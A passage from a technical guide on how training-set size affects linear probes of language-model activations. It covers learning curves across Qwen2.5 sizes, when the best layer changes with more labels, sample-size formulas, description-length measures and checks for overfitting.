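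Existing datasets were of little use for this. On 7 of 14 public safety datasets, a probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with 32 labels, and a classifier given only the words of the text also did well on most of them. When scores start that high, little of the learning curve is left to measure, which may be one reason such experiments are rare. The researchers therefore built new datasets from minimal pairs. One pair consists of the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and a false version that replaces the Army with the Marine Corps.

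They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5. For probes that read all layers at once, the results on truth follow two formulas. The first gives the error floor of a Qwen2.5 model with N billion parameters:

E(N) = 0.147 × N^−0.216

Each doubling of the model's size multiplies the floor by 0.86. The second formula adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,427/(3,427 + D√N)

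This is the learning curve from the worked example of layers A and B, with D0 equal to 3,427/√N. The 7B model has 7.6 billion parameters, which gives a floor of about 0.095. With 10,000 labels, the predicted error is about 0.14, so more labels could lower it by at most 0.045. When formulas of this kind were fitted to the smaller models in a family, they predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

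For a layer profile, the single-layer probes matter more. They read only the last token's vector. With D0 again as the half-way point, their more gradual learning curve is:

share of the gap left = 1/(1 + (D/D0)^0.61)

With the exponent at 0.61, going from half of the way to nine tenths takes about 37 times as many labels, compared with nine times as many under the formula for the all-layer probe. The halfway point depends heavily on model size. The shares in this table are calculated from the fitted formula, whose predictions differ from the measured errors by about 0.025 on average.

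| Qwen2.5 model | Hidden width | Half-way point (labels) | Gap left at 100 labels | At 1,000 | At 10,000 | At 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 1,788 | 85% | 59% | 26% | 8% |
| 7B | 3,584 | 99 | 50% | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| 72B | 8,192 | 15 | 24% | 7% | 2% | under 1% |

Probes on the larger models need far fewer labels, even though the wider layers give them more weights to fit. The probe on the 72B model has 8,192 weights and covers half the distance with 15 labels. The strength of the directions that carry the label seems to matter more than the number of weights.

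### What these experiments reveal about the peak layer

The full layer sweep in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* used truth as the task and 100,000 labels. The best layer was 64 to 80% of the way through, depending on the model. For example, it was layer 16 of 24 in the 0.5B model, 19 of 28 in the 7B model and 64 of 80 in the 72B model. In every model, error rose again after the best layer.

At 100,000 labels, the probes on all of these models had come most of the way to their floors (see the last column of the table). The sweep is therefore a fair guide to where the peak lies when labels are plentiful, but it can't show where the peak would lie with 500 or 1,000, which is closer to what most experiments have.

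In the rest of the study, the researchers chose a layer at every training size. For each single-layer probe, they tried five depths (40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of the way through, or eight depths for the Gemma-4 models) and picked one separately for each random draw. With 20 models, six tasks, ten training sizes and three draws, that makes about 3,600 choices. A table of the chosen depths by number of labels would be the best available test of whether the peak moves in transformers, but the learning curves plot only the error of the chosen probe. Even such a table would miss small shifts, since neighbouring depths tested in the 72B model are at least eight layers apart.

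The order of the layers could change as sentences are added. With 1,000 labels, the fitted curves put the probe's error about 0.14 above its floor in the 0.5B model and about 0.03 above it in the 72B model. In both models, this error from limited data is larger than the difference between the best layer and the last one in the sweep, where the last layer's error was higher by 0.084 in the 0.5B model and 0.018 in the 72B model. These figures don't show whether any layers do change places.

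### Choices that did reverse with more labels

Two other decisions about the probe did depend on the number of labels. One was the readout, where a learned weighting of the last 64 tokens did better than the last token alone once there were enough labels. Larger models needed fewer labels for this: 3,162 in the 1.5B model, 1,000 in the 7B model and 316 in the 32B model. In the 32B model, the lead later shrank to only 0.008 at a million labels.

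Another comparison was between a probe that reads one layer and a probe that reads all of them. With 32 labels, the single-layer probe did better at every model size, by as much as 0.28 in AUROC on the 72B model. The all-layer probe first did better at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. It has more information to draw on but also more weights to learn, with 100,352 on the 7B model compared with 3,584 for the single-layer probe. At a million labels, it was ahead by 0.08 on the smallest model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest, where one well-chosen layer was nearly as good as all of them.

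These results show that learning curves cross in current transformers, on a task that safety researchers care about, but they are weaker evidence about whether the peak layer moves. A probe on all layers has many more inputs than a probe on one layer, so its slow start is unsurprising. Probes on two single layers have the same number of inputs, and neighbouring layers hold much of the same information, so their learning curves are likely to be closer together. This makes a large reversal less likely, but it also makes it easier for small differences in learning speed to change which layer is ahead.

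### One training size for models of different sizes

Researchers often compare the layer profiles of several models using the same training sentences for each, which can be misleading. With 1,000 labels, the probe on Qwen2.5 0.5B still has 59% of its improvement left to make, compared with 7% for the probe on the 72B model. The large model's profile therefore mainly reflects how much a linear probe could read at each layer with enough labels, while the small model's profile also depends on how quickly the probe learns at each layer. If the two profiles peak at different relative depths, the cause could be a difference between the models or that one probe is much further along its learning curve.

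One way to reduce the problem is to give each model enough labels to leave the same share of the gap. Based on the fitted curves, leaving 20% takes about 17,000 labels for the 0.5B model, 960 for the 7B model and 150 for the 72B model. These figures are for whichever of the five depths was chosen, so a slow layer might need more. The alternative is to use enough labels to bring every model close to its floor, as in the sweep with 100,000.

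Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, causes the same problem as model size because it also makes probes learn faster. For truth on Qwen2.5, the half-way point was about 18 times lower for the instruction-tuned models than for the base models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* also compared a 7B model from another family, OLMo-3, before and after post-training. Post-training lowered the error from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16 with 1,000 labels, but only from 0.111 to 0.096 with a million. Someone with 1,000 labels would conclude that post-training made truth much more readable, though most of that difference disappears with more labels.

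The half-way point also differs between model families. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the fitted curves for truth reach it at about 30 labels in Qwen3.5 and about 400 in Gemma-4.

The same holds for different features within one model. The all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 needed about 30 times as many labels to reach the half-way point for judging truth as for detecting harmful requests hidden in a document or web page. If two probes were trained on the same small number of examples, a claim that one feature peaks earlier in the network than the other is therefore hard to interpret. The easier feature may be close to its final profile while the harder one is still changing.

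### A reversal between 52 and 100 prompts

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) describes a conclusion that changed with the training size. Motion diffusion models generate human movement, such as a person jumping forward, from a written prompt. They start from noise and remove it over many steps, estimating the finished movement at each step. Ghorbani wanted to know whether the layers contain physical information that this estimate doesn't yet show.

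One test used a linear probe to predict how well balanced the body would be in the finished movement. The probe read the 512 values in the last layer of an eight-layer transformer, a fifth of the way through the process. The competing prediction used a single number, the body's balance in the model's current estimate, with a simple calibration. Scores are R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains, where 1 is perfect.

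| Training prompts | Linear probe on the layer | Balance computed from the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.553 | about 0.78 |
| 52 | 0.744 | about 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.798 | about 0.78 |
| About 200 | 0.838 | about 0.78 |

The computed balance is a single number that needs almost no training, so its score hardly changes as prompts are added. The probe overtakes it between 52 and 100 prompts. A pilot study that trained on 52 prompts had found the computed balance ahead, by 0.832 to 0.814, which suggested that the layer contained less usable information than the computed balance. The larger experiment suggested that the layer contained more.

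This reversal is between 512 inputs and one, not between two layers, and that is about as large a difference in learning speed as an experiment could have. Still, it shows how slowly a linear probe on a transformer layer can improve even when the number of labels looks generous. Each prompt produced four movements of 30 recorded frames each, so 52 prompts gave up to 6,240 labelled frames, about 12 for every weight in the probe. But frames from one prompt overlap in content, as words from one sentence do, and the probe still had much to learn from new prompts. Probing datasets that fill a few templates with many different names have the same weakness.

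More data didn't change every comparison. Ghorbani also trained probes to predict how fast a jumping body would fall, and this time gave the model's whole estimate to an equally flexible, carefully tuned predictor. In one of the models, the layer's lead over the estimate shrank from 0.113 with 50 training prompts to 0.076 with 100, then levelled off at 0.075 with 186. On the balance task, the same kind of predictor put the estimate ahead of the layer, but the estimate's lead fell from 0.081 with 50 prompts to 0.060 with 100 and 0.026 with 200, and was still falling. Ghorbani concludes that "only a lead that persists as data grows is evidence about the model".

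That standard is sensible both for claims about what a layer contains and for comparisons between layers. It may be too strict for someone who has 200 labelled sentences, can't get more, and needs to know which layer will work best with those, since a layer's lead is useful to them even if it would disappear with more sentences.

The pilot study also tested on only 12 prompts, a problem that more training data would not have fixed. When Ghorbani repeated its exact split on the larger data with three random seeds, the layer's lead over the computed balance was −0.003, 0.022 and 0.049. With so few test prompts, the layer could have scored above or below the computed balance at the same training size.

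## How to choose the number of training sentences

No single number of training sentences suits every probing experiment. For one type of probe that judges truth, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* fitted a separate curve for each model and found that error fell halfway to its floor at about 8,200 labels on Qwen2.5 0.5B and 240 on the 72B model. To name a peak layer, researchers therefore have to measure how the layers' scores change with training size. They can stop collecting labels once the order of the leading layers stops changing.

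### A learning curve for each layer

The first step is a pilot with one or two hundred labelled sentences. It shows whether the probes beat a classifier that sees only which words occur, and roughly how much scores differ between layers. If every layer scores near chance or near 100%, the task probably needs changing before anyone labels more sentences.

Suppose a team then labels 2,000 sentences to probe a model with 32 layers. It keeps 400 for testing and trains probes on 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 of the others. The sizes double each time because 50 extra sentences matter a lot at the start of a learning curve and very little at the end. With eight random subsets at each of the first five sizes, plus the full 1,600, the team has 41 training sets and 1,312 probes to train. This takes little compute, since each sentence goes through the language model only once. Whitney and colleagues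 used 20 sizes with eight draws each for handwritten digits, and ten sizes with four draws each for ELMo. Each draw had a new random subset and new starting weights for the probe, and no experiment took more than an hour.

The probes for all layers should be trained on the same random subsets of sentences. An unusually easy or hard subset then affects every layer, and much of its effect cancels out when comparing layers. The variation between subsets becomes less informative at large sizes, because the subsets overlap. Two random sets of 800 from the same 1,600 sentences share about 400, so their scores will agree more closely than scores from two fresh samples would.

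To check whether the order of the layers has settled, the team can plot the best layer's average lead over each layer that scores close to it. A reasonable rule is to stop adding sentences if the same layer leads at the last three sizes and its lead is not shrinking. If the lead falls from 0.04 at 400 sentences to 0.03 at 800 and 0.02 at 1,600, it is losing 0.01 with each doubling and would be gone by 6,400, so the team should collect more sentences.

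Checking that the curves look flat is not enough, because small gains can still change how the layers rank. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) treats a curve as saturated when no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 to AUROC. That rule is sensible for building a detector but too coarse for ranking layers, which may differ by less than 0.01. A curve that gains 0.008 with each doubling counts as saturated, yet it would gain 0.032 over four doublings. The gains are also hard to measure, since the standard error of each was between 0.005 and 0.01 with eight draws per size.

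Scores close to the maximum can also make a curve look flatter than it is. An increase in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 is barely visible on a plot, but it halves the error (1 − AUROC). *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* therefore plots the error on a logarithmic scale.

### When the labels run out

Many experiments will run out of labels before the ranking of layers settles. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the labels for several public safety datasets ran out while the probes were still improving. A paper can still report which layer scored best at the largest training size, as long as it gives that size, the scores at smaller sizes, and any layers that were catching up with the best one. "With 1,600 training sentences, layer 14 scored best, but layer 20's gap behind it had halved since 400" is more useful than "the feature peaks at layer 14".

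If two layers' scores cross only when fitted curves are extrapolated, that is a good reason to collect more labels, but poor evidence that the layers really would change places. Such fits can be quite uncertain. Checkervarty fitted curves with four parameters to results from about six or seven training sizes. For 143 of the 424 curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for the half-way point spanned more than a factor of ten. Among curves that were still rising at the largest size, about half had an interval that wide. A curve that is rising slowly towards a high score can look much like one that is about to level off at a lower score.

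Whitney and colleagues accept that ordinary validation scores may be the right measure for someone who can't get more sentences and only needs the best detector from the ones they have.

### Estimating the sample size from a pilot

Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to calculate the training size from a pilot that compares two probing configurations, which can be two models, two types of probe or two layers. The main input is g, the difference between their accuracies in the pilot. The other inputs are |F|, the number of different probes that the chosen probe type allows, and δ, an accepted probability of failure, which they set at 10⁻⁸.

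The method uses a standard result from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of a probe trained on n examples is within √(2 ln(2|F|/δ)/n) of the best accuracy possible for that type of probe. If both probes are within g/2 of their best, the one that is ahead would stay ahead with unlimited data. Setting the bound equal to g/2 and solving for n gives:

n = 8 ln(2|F|/δ)/g²

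Based on the paper's numbers, a linear probe on 768 values requires about 384/g² training examples, where g is the pilot difference. That is 38,400 examples for a difference of 0.10 and 153,600 for a difference of 0.05. The paper splits its data 4:1:1 between training, validation and testing, so the total is 1.5 times the training size.

To check these recommendations, Zhu and colleagues measured statistical power at several dataset sizes. They repeatedly sampled from the test examples and counted how often the difference between two probes was significant under McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one probe got right and the other got wrong. Their target was a significant difference in 80% of the samples.

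The table shows four of the comparisons. The damaged BERT is a copy trained for 200 steps on scrambled text, and GloVe is the older set of word vectors. The ranges cover pilots of different sizes.

| Comparison and task | Pilot difference | Recommended training size | Training size with enough power |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT, swapped words | 0.088–0.149 | 17,331–49,647 | 1,024 |
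| BERT and GloVe, tense | 0.009–0.049 | 158,315–4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Linear probe and MLP, sentence length | 0.025–0.049 | 40,001–148,437 | 12,288 |
| Linear probe and MLP, swapped words | 0.007–0.022 | 801,472–7,757,460 | Not reached at about 65,500 |

In the first three comparisons, the recommended sizes were at least three times as large as needed, and often far larger. In the last one, the two probes were so similar that even the largest dataset was not enough to distinguish them. Zhu and colleagues call such a comparison collapsed and disregard the recommendation. To detect one early, they suggest repeating the pilot on different subsets and checking whether the same configuration performs best each time.

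The formula also contains a counting error. Each of the probe's 769 weights can take 2³² values, so there are (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible probes, but the paper counts only 2³² × 769. With the correct number, the required training size is about 137,000/g², roughly 360 times the paper's figure, and a difference of 0.10 would require nearly 14 million examples. The recommended sizes therefore don't have the guarantee the paper claims. They worked in the case studies because bounds of this kind are very cautious. The 1/g² rule is still worth keeping, and it means that a difference half as large needs four times the data.

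Layer comparisons are difficult for this method because the best layers tend to have similar scores. If two layers of BERT-base differ by 0.02 in a pilot, even the uncorrected formula gives 960,000 training sentences. Even when a test has high power, the order of the layers can change with more training data. With 1,000 labels, layer A from the earlier worked example has an error 0.139 lower than layer B's, which a moderately large test set would easily confirm, but layer B overtakes it at 7,100 labels. McNemar's test compares two trained probes, so it can't detect that one would improve faster with more training data.

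### What 1,200 examples per class can show

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, used much less data because of the earlier results. SentEval has about 120,000 examples for most of its tasks, and they used only 1,200 per class, which they put at around 1% of the data. They probed 12 layers of 25 models on seven SentEval tasks to test whether the probe accuracies could predict the models' scores on six other tasks after fine-tuning, which means training the whole model on a task.

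The small samples were enough for that purpose. Using the best three probe accuracies for each fine-tuning task cut the prediction error by an average of 66% compared with random inputs, and by 68% with only 400 examples per class. Of the 48 results, 16 changed by more than the estimated uncertainty with the smaller samples, 11 for the worse and 5 for the better.

However, the choice of layers was much less stable than the quality of the predictions. For each of the six fine-tuning tasks, the search picked the three probing accuracies that together best predicted fine-tuning performance, each from a particular layer and probing task. Only two of these 18 choices were the same with 400 examples per class as with 1,200. This is partly because the search picked the best of 95,284 combinations using only 25 models, so many combinations must have been almost equally good. According to the paper,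 the layers that best predict fine-tuning also need not be the ones where probes score highest. Still, the steady 66% and 68% don't show that 400 examples were enough to identify particular layers.

A layer profile with 1,200 examples per class can reveal large differences. The damaged BERT was about 13 percentage points worse than the original, so 1,024 training examples and 256 test examples were enough to tell them apart. BERT and GloVe were usually only 3 to 5 points apart on tense, and telling them apart took 16 times as many training and test examples. A profile with 1,200 examples per class could therefore show that the middle layers beat the first by 10 points, but it would be weak evidence that layer 7 beats layer 8 by half a point.

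### Description length

Accuracy at one training size doesn't measure how quickly the probe learned from the training data. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that takes this into account. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors for a dataset, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits she needs.

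In the version called the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Neither of them has a trained probe at first, so with K classes each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits, or 1 bit if there are two classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and continue until Bob has the whole set. The description length is the total:

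L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, pᵢ is the probability given by a probe trained on blocks 1 to i, and the sum runs over every i up to the second-to-last block. Each term in the sum is the log loss of a probe on labels it was not trained on, so the total is roughly the area under the learning curve.

The next table compares two invented layers, X and Y, on a two-class task. The blocks contain 100, 100, 200 and 600 labels.

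| Labels sent so far | X, bits per label in this block | Y, bits per label in this block | X, total bits | Y, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 180 | 195 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 280 | 335 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 460 | 455 |

After 400 labels, layer X has a shorter description length than layer Y, at 280 bits compared with 335. After all 1,000, layer Y has the shorter one, at 455 bits compared with 460. So when learning curves cross, the best layer by description length depends on the size of the dataset, as it does with accuracy.

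It is also slow to show that a different layer has become better. A probe trained on the first 400 labels already does better at layer Y, where it needs 0.20 bits per label for the next block, compared with 0.30 at the other layer. But layer Y's total is still 55 bits higher at that point, and the gap shrinks by only 0.1 bits per label, so closing it takes another 550 labels. Between 400 and 950 labels, the two measures would pick different layers.

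This also happened with the handwritten digits. At 31,936 examples, the compressed code had the highest validation loss in the comparison by Whitney and colleagues. Its description length (4,898) was still slightly shorter than that of the raw pixels (5,002) because it did much better with few examples.

### Fixing the loss instead of the training size

Whitney and colleagues proposed two measures that don't depend on dataset size once there is enough data to calculate them. Both require the experimenter to choose a tolerance, ε, which is the loss at which the task counts as solved. Let L(i) be the expected held-out log loss of a probe trained on i labels. The surplus description length adds up only the loss above the tolerance:

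SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

The sum has no upper limit on i, but it stops growing once the loss stays below ε. The ε sample complexity is simply the number of labels needed to reach the tolerance:

εSC = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

In the worked example, layer X is better on both measures at a tolerance of 0.5 bits. It has a surplus of 80 bits and needs 200 labels to reach the tolerance, while layer Y has a surplus of 135 bits and needs 400 labels. At a tolerance of 0.25 bits, layer Y has a surplus of 235 bits and still needs 400 labels. Layer X hasn't reached this tolerance by the last block, so its surplus of 210 bits and the number of labels used so far are only lower bounds. If its loss stayed at 0.30, its surplus would pass layer Y's after another 500 labels and keep growing.

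Whitney and colleagues tested these measures on the three layers of ELMo, using part-of-speech tagging and a tolerance of 0.1. Lower values are better in every row.

| Measure | Training examples | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 461 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Description length | 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Sample complexity | 461 | Over 461 | Over 461 | Over 461 |
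| Validation loss | 474,838 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Description length | 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Surplus description length | 474,838 | Over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| Sample complexity | 474,838 | Over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Description length is lowest at layer 0 with 461 examples and at layer 1 with 474,838. Validation loss is lowest at layer 1 at both sizes. So in this experiment, whether the best layer changes with the number of examples depends on the score. Description length is lowest at layer 0 in the small set because it includes the losses from the first few dozen examples, when probes on layer 0 learned fastest.

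With 461 examples, sample complexity doesn't rank the layers, because none of them has reached the tolerance. This is the main advantage of the approach, since the other two measures always rank one layer best, even when every probe is still poor.

The layers can be ranked using the larger set, but the exact figures depend on which sizes the experiment tried. The reported sample complexity is the first size tested at which the loss fell below 0.1. This was the largest size tested for layer 2 and about half that for layer 1. Under the paper's formal procedure, which is stricter than its table, a surplus is final only if the measured loss is at most half the tolerance, which would be 0.05 here. Neither layer reached that, so their surplus figures would also be lower bounds under the stricter rule.

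#### Choosing the tolerance

The drawback of this approach is that the choice of ε can decide which layer ranks first, as it did for layers X and Y. In the ELMo experiment, only layer 1 would have reached a tolerance of 0.085, but all three layers would have reached 0.2.

A developer may have a natural tolerance for error. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an object detector that only has to be right 80% of the time. For research, they suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the target. Any representation at least as good as the raw data can then reach this target. A claim about where a model represents tense has no such obvious target, so two teams could choose different tolerances and name different layers without either making a mistake.

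Still, a stated tolerance is better than an arbitrary, unreported training size. For a layer profile, the best solution is to report the sample complexity at several tolerances. If one layer needs the fewest labels at every tolerance, the choice of tolerance doesn't matter. If the order of the layers changes with the tolerance, readers can see where the curves cross.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid the choice by using the loss that the trained model reached. Their excess description length is the description length minus n times the final model's test loss. It works for a dataset of any size and needs only ordinary training results. They designed it to measure how much a language model learns during fine-tuning, and it is a poor way to rank layers. Suppose the final probes have test losses of 0.28 bits at layer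 X and 0.18 at layer Y. The excess is then 180 bits for X and 275 for Y. Layer Y's probe learned more from the labels, which could mean that it ended up more accurate or that it had more to learn. The excess would be small both for a layer that makes the feature obvious and for a layer from which the probe learned nothing.

### Whether description length is more stable than accuracy

Voita and Titov argue that description length is more stable than accuracy, which seems to contradict the ELMo experiment. They also probed ELMo for parts of speech. With one random seed, accuracy was 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, so the best layer changed. The two layers' description lengths stayed well apart across five seeds. In the main results, they were about 96,000 bits for layer 1 and 115,000 for layer 2. Description length also led to the same conclusions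 across ten probes of different sizes, while accuracy did not.

The two findings are compatible. Voita and Titov changed the seed and the probe but kept the same 950,028 labels, whereas Whitney and colleagues changed the number of labels. With all 950,028 labels, the two layers have almost the same final accuracy, so small random differences in training decide which scores higher. Description length also counts the earlier blocks, where layer 1 was clearly better. It compares layers more reliably over a given range of training sizes, but the result still depends on that range.

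Even with a fixed number of training sentences, the best layer can depend on which code is used. Voita and Titov also calculated a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, whereas the online code involves retraining the probe as labels arrive. On two of seven further tasks, the two codes were shortest at different layers. For labelling the relation between two words, the variational code was shorter at layer 1 (8,000 bits, against 8,400 at layer 2), while the online code was shorter at layer 2 (8,600 bits, against 8,800 at layer 1). The other task was labelling names, where the margins were small. On most of the remaining tasks, the differences between layers were much larger, and both codes were shortest at layer 1.

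In a small dataset, the early blocks can contain so few labels that the total codelength depends heavily on which examples come first. Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1% of the data, which is about 2,070 labels in their largest dataset but would be one label in a dataset of 1,000. Zhu and colleagues found that the labels in early blocks sometimes took more bits to encode than they would with guessing, especially when the classes were unbalanced. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order for every comparison or averaging over several orders. A layer sweep can do both by giving every layer the same set of random orders and averaging the results.

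### Variety in the training sentences

A learning curve shows how a probe's performance changes as it gets more sentences of the kind already in the dataset. The curve can level off because the probe has learned the feature, or because the dataset repeats the same few patterns. Checkervarty studied this with probes that monitor conversations for whether the situation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply could harm someone, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction.

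Four language models wrote the training conversations. The training sets ranged from 10 to 590 conversations, with eight random draws for most sizes. Each probe was tested on four to six kinds of conversation, depending on the concept. For high-stakes situations, these included medical notes and requests to software tools. For instruction following, they included needless refusals and replies that contradict a document the user supplied.

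The first three columns of results are medians for Gemma-3-27B. The half-way points are given in numbers of training conversations. The last column comes from three smaller models and shows how much of the probe's improvement from 10 to 590 conversations had occurred by 110, as a share of the total.

| Concept | Half-way point, same kind as the test | Half-way point, all kinds mixed | Improvement kept without the tested kind | Improvement reached at 110 |
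|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 95% | 78–88% |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% | 65–85% |
| Instruction following | 11 | 117 | 67% | 33–40% |

The range for instruction following leaves out the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose probes barely learned the task.

When the training conversations were of the same kind as the test, all three concepts needed about the same small number. The large differences appeared when the kinds were mixed. Examples of one high-stakes situation helped the probe recognise the others, so almost any example was useful. For instruction following, examples of needless refusals helped much less in detecting replies that contradicted their source, so the probe needed examples of each kind. Checkervarty estimates that this weaker transfer accounts for 79% of the gap in half-way points between instruction following and the other two concepts,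 and 66% in a repeat with conversations from existing datasets.

A few well-chosen examples could train a better probe than many poorly chosen ones. In probing for high-stakes situations, 80 conversations written from a description of the kinds of examples in the test gave better probes than 590 written from the concept's definition alone, whichever of the four models wrote them. More data could also make probes worse. When one of the models wrote conversations from the definition alone, the AUROC for instruction following fell from 0.78 with 80 conversations to 0.71 with 590.

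Checkervarty offers a way to estimate the effect before collecting a full dataset. The experimenter lists the K kinds of example that the concept covers, trains a probe on one kind at a time, and measures its AUROC on the others, T. The number of mixed examples needed to match one example of the right kind is then roughly:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If probes transfer perfectly, T is 1 and R is 1. If they transfer no better than chance, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For instruction following in existing datasets, K was 6 and T was 0.59, so R is about 5.1. The half-way point for a single kind was 17 examples, so the estimate for the mixture is 17 × 5.1, or about 87 examples, which is close to the measured 75. Across those datasets, the formula predicted R to within a factor of two for 12 of 14 kinds.

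The study probed only one layer of each model, so it can't show whether the variety of training sentences affects which layer performs best. Variety could easily matter, since a layer may separate the labels well within one kind of sentence but badly across kinds. A team with several kinds of sentence can test this by repeating the layer sweep with each kind left out in turn, keeping the number of training sentences the same. If the best layer depends on which kind is left out, the team should add new kinds of sentence before adding more of those it already has.

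## How to tell that a probe has overfitted

A probe can overfit by fitting noise in its training sentences, which hurts its performance on all new sentences, or by memorising words, which hurts it only on sentences whose words were not in the training set. Held-out scores reveal fitted noise but can miss memorisation when the held-out sentences reuse training words, so it is worth running several checks, starting with the quickest.

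### The gap between training and held-out scores

If a probe labels 98% of its training sentences correctly but only 70% of new ones, much of what it learned does not apply to new sentences. The training and held-out losses also help to locate the error floor. When a probe trains without a weight penalty, its held-out loss is above the floor, and its training loss is on average below it because the weights were fitted to the training sentences. If the training loss is 0.30 and the held-out loss is 0.40, more training sentences can probably lower the held-out loss by at most 0.10.

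This stops working when the hidden width exceeds the number of sentences. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the share of all possible labelings of n points that a linear classifier can reproduce without error. For a probe with d weights and a constant, the share equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin:

share = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ (n − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d

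The points must be in general position, which in a plane (d = 2) means that no three lie on a line. A straight line can then produce all 8 labelings of three points, 14 of the 16 labelings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labelings of six. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two impossible labelings give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

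You can't get more than n − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses, so the share is 100% whenever n is at most d + 1. The share falls to exactly half at n = 2d + 2, because 2d + 1 tosses must produce either at most d heads or at most d tails, and the two are equally likely. Without the constant, it falls to half at n = 2d.

For a model with a hidden width of 3,584, the theorem gives these shares:

| Training sentences | Random labelings that a linear probe can fit perfectly |
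|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 3,585 | 100% |
| 7,000 | 98% |
| 7,170 | 50% |
| 7,340 | 2% |

With 1,000 sentences, the probe can reach 100% training accuracy on any labels, because fitting them means solving 1,000 equations with 3,585 unknowns. This leaves more than 2,500 dimensions in which the weights can change without affecting any training prediction. The training loss can be close to zero at every layer, so it gives no useful lower limit for the floor.

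*The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) explains that logistic regression has no best set of weights when a boundary separates the two classes perfectly. Doubling weights that separate the classes always lowers the training loss, so without a penalty, the result depends on when the software stops. As the weights grow, the predicted probabilities move towards 0 and 1, and a few confident mistakes can then greatly increase the held-out log loss.

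Separable training data is common in practice. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each and found a separating boundary in 152 of the 168 cases. On a dataset called Common, it found one at 24 of the 28 layers, yet its carefully tuned probes classified no more than 75% of held-out examples correctly, even at the best layer of any of six models.

A probe with perfect training accuracy can still perform well on held-out data. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to tell factual answers from hallucinated ones. On the TruthfulQA dataset, each fold had about 3,308 training answers, fewer than the three models' widths of 3,584 or 4,096, so a linear probe could have fitted any labels. Without regularisation, the probes still reached an AUROC of 0.917 to 0.920 on held-out answers. Regularisation raised this to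 between 0.937 and 0.943.

For tasks that label single words, n is the number of labelled words, so 1,000 sentences may be enough to pass the threshold. Repeated or nearly identical sentences break the assumption of general position. Labels that depend on the activations, as they should in a probing experiment, can remain separable at larger n than random labels can.

The ratio n/d determines whether a probe can fit random labels, but it is a poor predictor of the probe's accuracy on new sentences. Gao and colleagues argue that accuracy depends mainly on n/d, and estimates based on their theory had a median correlation of 0.90 with measured accuracy across 12 settings. However, they varied only n within each setting and kept d fixed, so they could not separate the effect of n/d from that of n alone. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, wider models needed fewer labels, which the ratio alone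 would not predict.

### Random labels at every layer

The next check is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probes and see whether the held-out scores fall to chance. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) used a version of this check on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its probes used a model's activations to classify the image it had received as real or black, with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.99 at the best layer of each of the nine models. One possible objection is that a probe could separate any two groups of activations this well.

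To test this, Hong and Quan randomly split the activations for 1,000 real images into two classes of 500. They then trained the same kind of probe at every layer of three models, with five-fold cross-validation.

| Model | Layers | Mean balanced accuracy | Lowest layer | Highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 0.486 | 0.451 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 0.485 | 0.449 | 0.530 |
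| Pixtral-12B | 40 | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.513 |

No layer scored above 0.53. Guessing 1,000 labels at random would give a score with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so averages slightly below 0.5 are unremarkable. All the layers shared a single random labelling, which makes their scores rise and fall together. Using twenty random labellings would give a better estimate of the normal spread and a better baseline for the highest score, since the best of 40 chance scores will usually be somewhat above 0.5. In the hallucination study, Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.500 ± 0.003 with random labels.

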